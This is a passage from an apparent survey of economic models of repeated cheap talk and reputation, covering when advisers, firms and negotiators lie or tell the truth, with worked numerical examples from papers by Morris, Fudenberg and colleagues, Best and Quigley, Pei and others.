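Benabou and Laroque, like Sobel, assume that the honest sender never lies. Morris's good adviser receives the same kind of noisy signal as Benabou and Laroque's sender, but may lie now in order to be believed later. His bad adviser pushes in one known direction. One of his examples is a financial adviser who may secretly want to offload surplus stock, in which case he always wants the client to buy.

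The client wants to invest more when the share is more likely to rise, and a good adviser wants the same. The client and adviser deal with each other twice. In the second period neither kind of adviser has a reputation left to protect, so the good one reports her signal and the bad one says "buy". The client believes "don't buy" and discounts "buy" according to how strongly he suspects the adviser is bad. Both kinds of adviser therefore want to start the second period with a good reputation, the bad one to sell more stock and the good one so that her client will listen when she sees a bargain.

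If the good adviser tells the truth in the first period, the bad adviser must say "buy" more often than the good one does. If she didn't, saying it would not hurt her reputation, and she would say it every time. Because bad advisers say "buy" more often, any adviser who says it seems more likely to be bad.

Morris's formulas give the size of the effect. Suppose signals are right 75 percent of the time, suspicion starts at 20 percent, and the bad adviser gives both periods equal weight, in which case she always says "buy". Suspicion after the first period is then:

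| Announcement | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 25% | 50% |
| "Don't buy" | 0% | 0% |

An adviser who correctly recommended the share looks worse than before she spoke, while one who warned the client off a share that then soared has a perfect reputation. Being right still helps, since a 25 percent chance of being biased is better than a 50 percent chance, but it doesn't fully offset the suspicion raised by recommending the share.

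A good adviser who receives a favourable signal therefore has a reason to lie. If she says "buy", the client puts the chance of a rise at 67 percent, close to her own estimate of 75 percent. If she says "don't buy", he puts it at 25 percent and invests far too little, but she removes any suspicion about her. Under the squared-error scoring that Morris uses, the lie lowers the client's payoff now by 0.243 times the present stake and, by improving her later advice, raises his later payoff by about 0.0072 times the later stake. She should lie only if the later decision matters at least 34 times as much as this one. If suspicion starts at 80 percent instead of 20, the later decision need matter only about 7 times as much.

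So a moderate difference in stakes isn't enough to corrupt a good adviser in this example. The key period in Ettinger and Jehiel's game has a weight of 5, which would be below both thresholds. A decision that mattered a hundred times as much as the earlier ones would be well above them. The thresholds would be higher if the bad adviser also cared mostly about the later period, because she would then say "buy" less often, and saying it would harm an adviser's reputation less.

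### How concern for reputation destroys all information

Past the threshold, the good adviser sometimes says "don't buy" when she believes "buy" is the right advice. Morris proved that once the second period matters enough to her, babbling is the only equilibrium in the first period.

Caring more about her reputation gives a good adviser a stronger reason to set herself apart from bad ones. This makes the types easier to tell apart in many economic models, where the signal requires a fixed sacrifice, such as years spent on a degree. It does not here, because how much she sacrifices by saying "don't buy" depends on whether the client believes it. The more often good advisers say it regardless of what they know, the less he infers from it, the less harm the lie does, and the easier the next lie becomes.

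The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the first period's advice carried some information even though the good adviser cared almost entirely about the second. She would be willing to say "buy" only if it did almost no damage to her reputation, which requires good and bad advisers to say "buy" about equally often. But then the bad adviser could persuade with "buy" at almost no harm to her own reputation, so she would say it whatever her signal. She would no longer be behaving like the good adviser, which contradicts the previous step. The first period's advice must therefore be babbling, which carries no information.

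A longer relationship doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Morris's version with no final period, advisers babble whenever the current decision is unimportant enough, in any equilibrium where a better reputation is always worth more. He also gives an example in which a good adviser who is almost perfectly patient still won't always tell the truth, because she expects to be around long enough to benefit from a reputation she gained by lying.

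Learning about advisers affects the client in three ways: bad advisers moderate their advice to protect themselves, the client learns something about who is advising him, and good advisers may stop saying what they think. Morris shows that any of these effects can dominate. If the third does, the client might do better if he could promise in advance to forget the first period, since he would then at least hear honest advice during it.

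If a client feared two kinds of bad adviser with opposite biases, instead of one with a known bias, neither announcement would look worse than the other. A good adviser could then report truthfully if there were only two possible signals. With a wider range of signals, Morris expects advisers to shift their announcements towards the middle. The client is also more likely to recognise a good adviser who likes telling the truth even when nobody believes her. And if the client let the good adviser make the decision, she could prove her motives by buying less than even she thought wise, which a bad adviser would dislike too much to copy.

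### Records that reward the right appearance

In Morris's model, a record still distinguishes somewhat between good and bad advisers, unless they are babbling. But advisers improve their records by habitually saying things that a biased person would not say. A client who keeps the adviser he least suspects of bias may therefore be keeping the one who talked him out of the best investments.

Well-meaning advisers distort their reports away from those of the type they don't want to resemble. In Morris's model, this makes the good adviser err towards caution. In the market version by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2007), the type to avoid resembling is too gloomy, so well-meaning advisers inflate their forecasts.

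Saying nothing can also improve a reputation. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, model an analyst who privately knows whether he is competent and chooses when to predict a future event. His reputation gradually rises while he stays silent. Any prediction hurts it in the short run, and a later prediction hurts it more. The receiver is worried about incompetence here rather than lying, but has the same difficulty comparing records, because an analyst with no embarrassing predictions may have made few predictions at all.

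The percentage of true announcements is a poor summary of a record. A receiver would also want to know which announcements the sender made, what a sender with bad motives would have said in the same periods, and how often the sender had something to say but kept quiet. Even then, if a sender has always made reassuring announcements, the receiver may not be able to tell whether the sender was honest throughout or learned which statements receivers reward.

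### What an audit would have to uncover

All of these results depend on what receivers learn afterwards. In each of the four models below, the receiver eventually sees the true state of the world.

| Model | What the sender knows | What the receiver never sees | Effect of a false announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | The truth | Nothing relevant | Exposes the sender |
| Benabou and Laroque | A noisy signal | The signal | Raises suspicion, but never to certainty |
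| Morris | A noisy signal | The signal | Depends on which way the announcement leaned |
| Mathevet and colleagues | The truth | Nothing relevant | Raises suspicion, because the trusted type also misreports |

Checking outcomes more carefully would therefore change nothing, because receivers in Benabou and Laroque's model and in Morris's lack evidence of what the sender knew when she spoke.

Both results can disappear if that evidence is available. Morris shows that if the adviser's information were perfect, there would always be an equilibrium in which both good and bad advisers tell the truth in the first period, provided they care enough about the second. The same holds if the adviser can prove afterwards which signal she saw. This equilibrium requires the client to treat every misreport as a sign of a bad adviser, even one that looks unselfish. If he forgave misreports that look unselfish,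 good advisers would again have a reason to make them.

Occasional audits may be enough to keep opposed senders truthful in the first period. In the two-period game with a 10 percent error rate, suppose the receiver can sometimes inspect what the sender saw, after acting on the first announcement but before hearing the second. If the receiver inspects just over half of first announcements, every opposed sender tells the truth in the first period. If the second period matters twenty times as much as the first, inspecting about 13 percent is enough, because a sender found lying has much more to lose.

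The audit doesn't tell the receiver which senders are opposed, because every sender passes it. The receiver's suspicion stays at 20 percent, and opposed senders lie when the large stake arrives. The unaudited record was slightly more revealing because some opposed senders lied early, which made the receiver more suspicious of them. Audits of past announcements make ordinary announcements more reliable, but this can make the record a worse guide to the announcement with the large stake. To protect itself in that period, the receiver would have to inspect the evidence before acting, and the announcement would then no longer be cheap talk.

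In many fields even later inspection is impossible. Morris says his theory applies where information is "soft", meaning it rests on an expert's tacit judgment, which she couldn't document even if she wanted to. A sender can most easily claim an honest mistake about information of this kind. A sender who announces what she has already done has less excuse, since she can hardly have received a bad signal about her own conduct. She can still say that circumstances changed, or that a device she relied on failed.

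Financial regulators have tried auditing insiders' trades rather than their knowledge. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* examines rules that make insiders publish certified reports of their trades, which Benabou and Laroque had raised as a possible check on manipulative announcements. A certified purchase proves that the trader bought, but not that he had any information. An uninformed trader can buy, let the disclosure push the price up, and sell. Some traders in Gelsomini's model do this, and those least likely to have inside information are the most tempted. He concludes that certified disclosure makes traders indifferent about issuing announcements but does not prevent equivalent manipulation through their trades.

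A rule that takes away the profit works better in his model. American law makes company officers and directors give up what they earn by reversing a trade within six months. Under that rule, their disclosures become fully informative, but it also discourages some legitimate trades that would have made prices more accurate. In the 1989 version of their paper, Benabou and Laroque had similarly favoured considering limits on insiders' trading where truthfulness is hard to verify.

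## What a patient sender gains by keeping its word

A promise is about what the sender will do next, whereas insiders who disclose their trades report what they have already done. Receivers can usually find out whether the sender kept a promise. In the early 1990s, Archibald Cox Jr. failed to pay high bonuses he had promised at the investment bank First Boston, and many key employees left for its rival Merrill Lynch. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) mention this case before asking what a sender that cares a great deal about the future can gain from a reputation for keeping its word.

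A reputation for keeping one's word can be worth more than a reputation for one particular action, because circumstances change. A firm known for always working hard has to do so even on days when this costs more than it brings in. If the firm is known instead for keeping its word, it can tell customers on those days not to expect much without losing the trust of later customers.

### A firm that chooses its own promises

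In the main example, a firm serves a new customer in each period. It first learns privately whether its costs are good or bad this time. Then it announces how hard it intends to work. The customer decides whether to trust it, and the firm chooses its actual effort. The payoffs (firm's first) are:

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, good costs | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
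| High effort, bad costs | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low effort, good or bad costs | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The customer gains from trusting the firm if high effort is more likely than low effort. The firm prefers low effort whatever the customer does.

Suppose costs are good 60 percent of the time. If the firm could bind itself to a policy, it would deliver high effort when costs are good, earning 1, and openly choose low effort when they are bad, earning 0. Its commitment payoff is therefore 0.6 per period. (It could earn even more by sometimes shirking at random, but Fudenberg and colleagues set such policies aside.)

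Without announcements, customers can judge the firm only by its past effort. In one equilibrium the firm works hard in every period, because a single lapse would end customers' trust. It earns 1 in 60 percent of periods and loses 1 in the other 40 percent, so its average payoff is only 0.2 per period.

Now suppose the firm makes announcements and customers think it may be honest. Unlike Sobel's friend, the honest firm in this model has the same preferences as an opportunistic firm and chooses its announcements to suit itself. But it always does what it has announced, while an opportunistic firm can do something else. Customers hear the current announcement and know whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but not what it had promised.

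### A perfect record that earns no trust

An honest firm can earn nothing in equilibrium here, even though promising high effort when costs are good and then delivering it might seem enough to earn close to 0.6.

Suppose customers believe that any firm that promises high effort is opportunistic and about to shirk. An honest firm that makes this promise has to work hard for a customer who doesn't trust it, and loses 1 or 3. It does better by announcing low effort and earning 0. An opportunistic firm also announces low effort. Since no firm promises high effort, customers never see anything that contradicts their belief.

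Every firm in this equilibrium keeps its promises, but it promises very little effort. An honest firm could defy the customers' belief by promising high effort and delivering it at a loss. The next customer would see only that the firm had kept its word, which would not distinguish it from any other firm. Fudenberg and colleagues found that low payoffs remain possible even if customers can see all the firm's past announcements and actions.

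The good adviser in Morris's model faces a similar problem because truthful advice can make her look biased, but she can avoid this by lying. An honest firm cannot lie about its effort, so it avoids a promise that would make it look dishonest, even though it would have kept it.

The paper's second theorem generalises the example. If every action is always available to the sender and receivers see only whether it kept its word, even a very patient sender of either type does badly in some equilibria. In games like the example, where the sender dislikes effort and benefits from being trusted, it may get no more than the lowest payoff receivers could force on it.

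### Why occasional constraints help

The first theorem shows that a small change removes these bad equilibria. Suppose that in 1 percent of periods the firm can only work hard, and in another 1 percent it can only shirk. For example, a firm may expect an inspection that makes poor work too risky, or a contractor may be too ill to do good work. Customers can't tell which periods these are.

An honest firm that can only work hard has to promise high effort, whatever anyone thinks of the promise. Customers therefore know that honest firms make this promise at least 1 percent of the time, so it can no longer prove that a firm is opportunistic.

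There is a limit to how long customers can go on disbelieving a firm that keeps its word. Let h be the probability they give to the firm being honest. They will distrust a promise of high effort only if they think it is broken at least as often as it is kept. An honest firm makes this promise with probability at least 0.01 and always keeps it, so the probability of a kept promise is at least 0.01h. When customers distrust the promise, the probability of a broken one must therefore also be at least 0.01h. If the firm then keeps its word, Bayes' rule raises h to at least h/(1 − 0.01h), which lowers 1/h by at least 0.01.

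If half of all firms are honest, 1/h starts at 2 and can never fall below 1, so there are at most 100 periods in which customers would distrust an honest firm's promise of high effort. The limit is 25 periods if 80 percent of firms are honest and 900 if 10 percent are. These limits hold in every equilibrium, however pessimistic the customers are.

For a sufficiently patient firm, those periods hardly matter. Fudenberg and colleagues give its guaranteed payoff as (1 − e)p − 7e(1 − p), where p is the chance of good costs and e is the chance of each restriction. With p at 0.6 and e at 0.01, this is about 0.57. Their more general formula gives a slightly higher payoff of 0.59, because in 59.4 percent of periods the firm earns 1, and in only 0.4 percent does it lose 1 by having to work hard despite bad costs. Both figures are close to the commitment payoff of 0.6 and far above the 0.2 the firm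 earned in the equilibrium without announcements.

However, the firm may have to be very patient. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first 100 periods carry about a tenth of the total weight. With 0.95, they carry more than 99 percent, and the guarantee is worth almost nothing. Rarer restrictions bring the guaranteed payoff closer to 0.6 but delay it. If each restriction occurred in one period in a thousand and half of firms were honest, the firm could face 1,000 periods of distrust.

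The guarantee also covers opportunistic firms, since they can make the same promises and keep them. A customer who sees a long clean record may be dealing with an opportunist that has found honesty profitable. When costs are bad, the opportunist could gain 2 by falsely promising high effort. If the lie ended customers' trust for good, the firm would lose about 0.6 in every later period, a present value of about 59 at a discount factor of 0.99. It will therefore be honest in ordinary periods but lie when the gain from lying is more than about 30 times the usual amount.

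### Promises a firm turns out to be unable to keep

Honest firms sometimes have to break promises they meant to keep. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses in newly acquired foreign businesses then wiped out the surplus. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), the journal version of the same work, models an honest firm that keeps its word whenever it can, but may make a promise before learning that it can't keep it.

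The guarantee still holds if the firm, when it makes a promise, usually knows what it will be able to do. The number of periods in which customers distrust the firm no longer has a fixed limit, but those periods' share of its total payoff shrinks towards zero as the firm becomes better informed and more patient.

The guarantee can also fail if customers know too much about the past. When they see only whether the firm kept its word, an opportunist can build a reputation for honesty by keeping it. When they see every past promise and action, it also has to make the promises an honest firm would have made, which may not be profitable. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the firm then earns less than its commitment payoff. The guarantee holds if customers know the details of only a limited number of past periods. In the earlier paper, they compare this to retail markets in developing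 economies, where people forget exactly what a seller promised but remember whether the seller could be trusted.

If the firm announced its costs instead of its intended effort, its reputation for truthfulness would not guarantee the commitment payoff, because customers could believe everything it said about its costs and still expect it to shirk.

### Whether full honesty is the best policy

Fudenberg and colleagues compare the firm's payoff with the best payoff it could get by committing to a predictable policy. But a sender might prefer to commit to lying some of the time. Best and Quigley (*Persuasion for the Long-Run*, 2016) ask whether a good record can make such a policy work.

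In one example, a construction firm proposes one project to each of a long line of single-term mayors. One project in three is good for the city. The mayor gains 1 by approving a good project, loses 1 by approving a bad one, and gets 0 if she rejects it. The firm gains 1 from any approval. It knows whether the project is good and recommends that the mayor approve or reject it. Each new mayor can see what the firm told her predecessors and how their projects turned out.

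If the firm is always honest, mayors approve the good third of its projects, and both sides earn 1/3 per term on average. If the firm could instead commit to recommending every good project and half of the bad ones, it would recommend two thirds of its projects, half of them good. The mayor would be just willing to approve them, so the firm would earn 2/3 on average and the mayor nothing.

Concern for its record can keep the firm honest. If mayors would never believe it again after one lie, the firm would gain 1 now by recommending a bad project but lose 1/3 in every later term. The firm does better by staying honest than by lying when the discount factor is above 3/4.

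But however patient the firm is, it cannot earn 2/3, or anything above 1/3. To recommend exactly half of its bad projects, it must expect the same total payoff from lying as from telling the truth whenever a bad one comes up. Suppose it happens to tell the truth about every bad project. It must do as well as it would have done by lying, but mayors have approved only its good projects, so it has averaged at most 1/3. The firm can therefore expect no more than 1/3 in any equilibrium.

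The firm can still lie in equilibrium, but later punishment takes away whatever it gained. In one such equilibrium, it recommends half of its bad projects until mayors catch it in a lie, and they then ignore it for a time. The firm earns 2/3 per term while mayors believe it and nothing while they ignore it. The periods of distrust must make up half of the total weight to bring its average down to 1/3, which is what it would earn by being honest. The mayors get nothing in this equilibrium.

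Best and Quigley prove a general version of this result. When receivers later learn exactly what the sender knew, a sender that relies on its record can match its commitment payoff only if its best committed policy is honest. They call a policy honest if the sender always makes the same announcement when it knows the same thing. A sender that always stays vague or always says nothing is honest in this broad sense, but one that sometimes passes off a bad project as good is not.

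Mayors can see whether a report was false, but not whether the firm is sticking to its policy of lying about bad projects half the time. Best and Quigley suggest that each term the firm shake a coin under a cup and peek at it. The firm recommends every good project, and recommends a bad one only if the coin shows heads. The mayor lifts the cup after making her decision. When she decides, she still expects the firm to lie about a bad project half the time, but afterwards everyone can check that it followed the rule. Nobody needs to punish a lie that the rule called for, so a patient firm can earn its full 2/3.

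In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) objected that the coin device requires some commitment power after all, because the sender would benefit from misreporting the coin and the device works only if the sender can't tamper with it. Best and Quigley also consider a trusted go-between that reviews many reports together and punishes the sender only if there were too many lies. The go-between has to hide the date of the next review from receivers, since an impatient sender would lie mostly at the start of each review period, and receivers who knew when that was would ignore the sender then.

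### A reputation for being mostly honest

In Best and Quigley's example, mayors know exactly what the firm wants, so they learn nothing about it from its record. Mathevet and colleagues use the same payoffs, but allow the sender to be a type that automatically lies at a fixed rate. This change lets a patient sender exceed the limit that Best and Quigley found. The example of the health agency with occasional false alarms uses this model.

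Suppose the mayors think the construction firm may be a type that always recommends good projects and also recommends 45 percent of the bad ones. If they were sure of this, they would follow its advice, because slightly more than half of the projects it recommends are good. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient opportunistic firm then earns at least about 0.63 (1/3 + 0.45 × 2/3), almost its full commitment payoff.

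The firm must still be indifferent between lying and telling the truth about a bad project, but telling the truth now also improves its reputation. If it told the truth about one bad project after another, its reputation would eventually be high enough to exploit, as the health agency did. Because telling the truth lets the firm gain from later lies, the argument that held it to 1/3 no longer applies.

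Over a middle range of reputations, this is enough to hold the firm to a moderate rate of lying without any wasteful punishment. The mayor follows every recommendation, and the firm loses just enough reputation from a lie to cancel the immediate gain. When its reputation is poor, the mayors may also have to punish lies in ways that leave both sides worse off. As the firm becomes more patient, the middle range expands to cover almost every reputation. In the firm's best equilibrium, its rate of lying about bad projects approaches the ideal rate of one half. (Mathevet and colleagues prove this on the assumption, which held in nearly all of their computations for patient senders, that the sender lies more often the better its reputation.)

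As in Cripps and colleagues' model, the mayors eventually discover that the firm is only imitating another type. But if the firm lies only slightly more often than that type, the discovery takes so long that it hardly affects a very patient firm's payoff.

A less patient sender can do badly by imitating a type whose lying rate is too close to the ideal. In numerical examples with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, imitating a type that lied in 20 percent of bad cases was better for the sender than imitating one that lied in 30 percent, even though 30 percent was closer to the ideal. This held at every reputation up to 85 percent. When the imitated type lies nearly as often as the opportunist, one true report hardly distinguishes them. The sender therefore gains little reputation by telling the truth, and takes too long to build a reputation it can exploit.

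Nearly all the benefit of such a reputation goes to the firm. If mayors were certain that the firm was the type that recommends 45 percent of bad projects, they would be right to follow its advice, but doing so would earn them only about 0.03 per term, compared with 1/3 from a fully honest firm.

### Senders who dislike lying

A type that lies at a fixed rate regardless of its own interests is convenient to assume but may be hard to find in real life. The journal version of Pei's work, *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023), does without one. Every sender in the model acts in its own interest, and senders differ only in how much they dislike lying. If approval is worth 1 to the sender, lying lowers its payoff by some amount below 1, which only the sender knows. All senders would therefore lie about a bad project if they expected the mayor to believe them and had no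 later mayors to consider.

Even so, a patient sender can gain from the mayors' uncertainty. If p is the share of good projects, c is the sender's own cost of lying and C is the highest cost that mayors think possible, the most it can earn in any equilibrium approaches

p × [1 + (C − c)/(2p + C(1 − 2p))].

With one good project in three, a sender that doesn't mind lying at all can earn up to:

| Highest lying cost the mayors think possible | Highest average payoff |
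|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Almost 1 | Almost 0.67 |

The formula does not depend on how common reluctant liars are. If they are rare, a sender takes longer to persuade mayors that it may be one of them, but the delay matters little to a patient enough sender. The most reluctant liar has no more trustworthy type to imitate, so it gains nothing from the uncertainty and can earn at most 1/3.

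In the equilibria that Pei constructs, both kinds of sender sometimes lie about bad projects, but reluctant senders do so less often. Each true report about a bad project therefore improves a sender's reputation, and each lie damages it, though the sender can later rebuild it. Because reluctant senders also lie, the other kind of sender loses only part of its reputation with a single lie. If a sender lies too often, the mayors stop learning about it and trust it less often from then on.

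These are the best equilibria for the sender. Pei doesn't show that people would end up in one of them, and he calls his main result a "proof of concept". The constructions also rely on a particular simple game. But they show that a patient sender can sometimes profit from a reputation for partial honesty when mayors are certain it would lie if lying had no consequences.

Adding a few senders who find lying so painful that they never do it can make the others worse off. A somewhat less scrupulous sender, who dislikes lying only slightly more than it likes approval, can copy them and receive the full reward for honesty, so it has little reason to lie. Unscrupulous senders can hide their lies only if more scrupulous senders sometimes lie too.

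The problem disappears if senders can also say at the outset whether they are ethical. In one equilibrium, mayors believe this cheap talk and expect complete honesty from anyone who claims to be ethical. Ethical senders are happy with that, and the others don't want to imitate them because complete honesty would give them a payoff of only 1/3.

All of these models let receivers compare old announcements with the facts. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, study the case where receivers remember the announcements but never learn the facts. Suppose mayors know only that the firm recommended two thirds of its past projects. It may have recommended every good project and half of the bad ones, or it may have chosen two thirds at random, in which case its advice is worthless.

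Without some preference over how it chooses projects, the firm could compile the same record with useful or useless advice. But if it slightly dislikes lying, then among all the ways to recommend two thirds of its projects, it prefers the one that involves the fewest lies, which is to include every good project. Mayors who understand this can infer how the firm chooses from how often it recommends. Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient sender can secure its commitment payoff in a broad class of such cases, provided that receivers think it may be a type that follows the ideal policy automatically.

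### Starting again after a lie

The construction firm's honesty in Best and Quigley's example depended on a threat never to believe it again after one lie. If one mayor stayed in office indefinitely, she and the firm might both prefer to renegotiate after a lie and start over.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* considers only equilibria that the sender and receiver would never both want to renegotiate. An equilibrium prescribes how the two should behave after each possible history. It is ruled out if, after some history, both would prefer to switch to what it prescribes after a different one. This rules out punishing a lie with permanent disbelief, since both would prefer to return to the behavior prescribed when the sender has been truthful.

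The main theorem assumes that the receiver has a single best action in each state of the world, and a different one in each. It also assumes that in some states the sender would prefer an action that is best for the receiver in another state. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium that passes the test gives the receiver less than it would get by learning the whole truth and acting on it. The shortfall is at least a fixed amount, however patient the two parties are.

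The receiver has to accept less than its ideal payoff in normal times so that it is willing to punish the sender when necessary. Suppose it already gets its ideal payoff. It will then punish a lie only if it does at least as well during the punishment, which it can do only by hearing the truth and acting on it. But the sender can profitably lie to a receiver who acts on whatever it hears, so this does not punish the sender.

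The paper's simplest example resembles the mayor's problem. The receiver, here the mayor, earns 1 for each correct decision and nothing for a mistake. The sender always wants approval, and two projects in three are bad. The mayor would earn 2/3 on average if she rejected everything, and 1 if she always heard the truth and followed it. In the efficient equilibria that survive renegotiation, her average can get close to 5/6 but no higher.

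She does this by sharing some of the benefit of honesty with the firm. The firm always tells the truth, and the mayor follows its advice three quarters of the time. The rest of the time she approves the project whatever the firm has said. This gives the firm an average of 1/2, more than the 1/3 it would earn if she always followed honest advice. If it lies, she starts rejecting everything half of the time and following its advice the other half. The firm can then get no more than 1/2 even by lying, while she still earns 5/6 if it tells the truth, so she has no reason to call off the punishment. (These are the limiting figures. In an actual equilibrium she has to settle for slightly less than 5/6, so that the punishment costs the firm something.)

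The result also applies when the sender wants only a somewhat higher decision than the receiver does, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The receiver then has to compromise between the decision it wants and the one the sender wants. If the states are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the receiver's loss is the squared error, its smallest loss in an efficient equilibrium of this kind rises towards 0.017 as the sender's bias increases. If it ignored the sender, its loss would be 0.083. The receiver therefore still benefits a good deal from repeated talk, even if it can't credibly threaten to disbelieve the sender forever.

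The theorem holds even if the parties see only the state, the announcement and the decision in each period, not each other's full plans. But it can fail if the receiver has two equally good decisions and one of them hurts the sender, because the receiver can then punish a lie without lowering its own payoff.

The theorem formally covers two long-lived parties who know each other's preferences, not a succession of one-term mayors. But a new mayor would also prefer honest advice to none, and her predecessor's quarrel gives her no new information about what the firm wants. Fudenberg and colleagues' customers are more like Sobel's receiver, because if the firm commits a breach they know it could have avoided, they can be certain it is opportunistic.

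## Claiming to be bound at the decisive moment

A customer who trusts a false promise of good work discovers the lie when poor work arrives, but someone who hears a false commitment claim discovers the lie only by resisting it. Suppose a union leader tells a company, shortly before a strike that would badly damage both sides, that she has signed away her power to call it off. If the company meets her demands, the strike doesn't happen and her record stays clean even if she lied.

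*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) describes the same gap in the chain-store game. A competitor's decision to stay out doesn't change anyone's estimate of the chance that the shop is tough, so if everyone is afraid to enter, the shop can keep a reputation that nobody has tested.

Even a fight is weaker evidence about a commitment claim than about a shop's toughness, because toughness is permanent while a commitment usually concerns one dispute. If a union leader couldn't stop a strike last year, that doesn't prove she can't stop this one.

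A successful bluff does not appear in the record as a false claim, so the bluffer has nothing to erase. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a seller that can supply poor quality and then erase the entry at low cost. Buyers still learn something from the length of the record, and a patient opportunistic seller supplies good quality to lengthen it. As its good record grows, however, its reputation rises while the probability that it supplies good quality falls. Receivers of commitment claims are worse placed than these buyers if they count every undisproved claim as a good entry, because successful bluffs then lengthen the record.

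Testing the claim may also be ruinous. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the honest firm could win over distrustful customers by repeatedly keeping its promises at a small loss. But an honest union leader who is not believed proves her claim by calling the strike that both sides wanted to avoid, and the company may not survive even one strike.

Finally, more may be at stake at the decisive moment than in everything that comes later. The moment can then resemble the last town in the chain-store game, even if the relationship continues. If an unbound sender would lose more by carrying out the threat than any later reputation is worth, it will back down when the receiver resists. A sender with nothing comparable left to lose also has little reason not to bluff.

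### The point at which a receiver should yield

An invented example shows how much a clean record can contribute. If the company yields, its payoff is 0. If it resists, it gets 3 when the leader is not bound and calls off the strike, and −10 when she is bound and the strike goes ahead. If the probability that she is bound is x, the expected payoff from resisting is 3(1 − x) − 10x, which is negative when x is above 3/13, or about 23 percent. Above that threshold the company should yield, even if it thinks her claim is probably false. Dilmé and Kolb's last competitor follows the same rule and stays out when the chance of a tough shop exceeds k/(c + k), where k is its gain from entering unopposed and c its loss in a fight.

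Suppose 20 of every 100 leaders are honest and the other 80 are opportunists. Honest leaders are bound 30 percent of the time and claim to be bound only then, so six of the 100 make a true claim. Opportunists are never bound. Some have been exposed by earlier lies, and the company ignores their claims. The rest have clean records, and all of them falsely claim to be bound.

| Opportunists who arrive clean and bluff | Probability that a clean leader's claim is true | Company's best reply | Company's average payoff |
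|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 7% | Resist | 2.22 |
| 40 | 13% | Resist | 2.22 |
| 20 | 23% | Either | 2.22 |
| 8 | 43% | Yield | 2.58 |
| None | 100% | Yield | 2.82 |

The averages cover all 100 leaders, including those who make no claim. A company that knew nobody's past and resisted every leader would average 2.22. Checking records improves on that only once they have exposed more than three quarters of the opportunists. At exactly three quarters, the chance that an unexposed leader is an opportunist has fallen from 80 percent to 50, but 20 bluffers still make the claim, compared with six honest leaders, because most honest leaders are not bound and say nothing.

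The result is sensitive to how often honest leaders really are bound. If they were bound 3 percent of the time instead of 30, the record would have to expose all but two of the 80 opportunists before the company had reason to yield. The same person needs a much stronger record to be believed about having done something rare than about having done something common.

How many opportunists reach the decisive moment with a clean record depends on what they expect the claim to achieve. If fewer than 20 did, the company would yield to every claimant with a clean record, and any opportunist would pass up a few small lies to win the prize. If more than 20 did, they would all bluff, the company would resist, and they would gain nothing by having passed up the small lies. So if everyone understands the game and a failed bluff brings no further penalty, the number settles at 20, and the company yields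 just often enough to make up for the lies they passed up. If those lies were worth 1 in total and the prize is worth 50, the company yields to one claim in 50. An honest leader who is bound then ends up with a strike 49 times out of 50, despite her perfect record.

The result reverses if a strike is sufficiently damaging. If the company would lose 100 from a strike instead of 10, it should yield whenever the chance that the sender is bound exceeds 3/103, or about 3 percent. The 7 percent in the first row of the table is more than enough. Every opportunist can then keep a clean record and bluff, and the company yields even though it correctly believes that each sender making the claim is 93 percent likely to be lying. Its average payoff falls to 0.42, but resisting everybody would give it −3.18. In this example, the reversal occurs at a loss of 40, beyond which the sender only needs to have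 avoided exposing herself.

She may not need even that. A known liar can sign away her power as easily as an honest leader can, and a company that thought there was a 5 percent chance she had done so would also have to yield to her when the loss was 100. Her record is direct evidence only of her honesty, not of whether she is bound.

The company must also consider leaders who are free to back down but don't. If an unbound leader would let the strike go ahead one time in five, out of pride or anger, the chance of a strike in the first row rises from 7 percent to 26, and the company should yield even with the loss at 10. In a laboratory game about deterring entry, Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, found that costless threats kept opponents out in the early periods and that the players who made them became more eager to fight afterwards. A false claim to be bound could similarly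 make a leader somewhat less willing to back down.

### What small truths and earlier claims reveal

An opportunist tells the truth about small matters when lying would gain it little, which limits what such truths reveal. They may reveal even less if they concern a different subject from the decisive announcement. The appendix to *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* models when a state's firmness in one matter should lead a rival to expect firmness in an international crisis. The state privately knows how much fighting in the crisis would hurt it. Before the crisis, it stands firm or backs down in another matter, possibly a domestic one, while the rival watches. What the rival learns depends on how likely standing firm is to hurt the state equally in both matters, and on how important the first matter is compared with the crisis.

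An example using the model's formulas shows the size of the effect. Suppose the state values the disputed issue at 0.5, has an even chance of winning a fight, and has a cost of fighting that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It would fight if that cost were below 0.25, so the rival initially puts the chance that it would fight at 25 percent. Suppose too that the state's cost is certain to be the same in the first matter and the crisis, and that the rival finds fighting costly enough to be deterred by its beliefs about whether the state would fight. If the state stands firm in a first matter as important as the crisis, the rival's estimate rises to 33 percent. If the first matter was ten times as important, it rises to 83 percent. If the first matter was only two thirds as important, the estimate stays at 25 percent, because every state would have stood firm to avoid a later challenge.

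When the costs in the two matters are unrelated, firmness in the first gives the rival no reason to expect firmness in the second. The model concerns states that took costly action, which is stronger evidence than a true but costless statement. A union leader reports membership figures accurately when much less is at stake than in an impending strike, and those reports have little to do with whether she has signed a binding commitment.

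Earlier commitment claims are a closer match, and although the successful ones were never tested, the company can still count them. If honest leaders are bound in 30 percent of disputes and opportunists claim to be bound in all of them, each claim multiplies the odds that the leader is an opportunist by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the company starts with a probability of 50 percent, one claim raises it to 77 percent, a second to 92 and a third to 97. A leader who has won every dispute by saying she was bound is therefore almost certainly an opportunist, even if she has never been caught lying.

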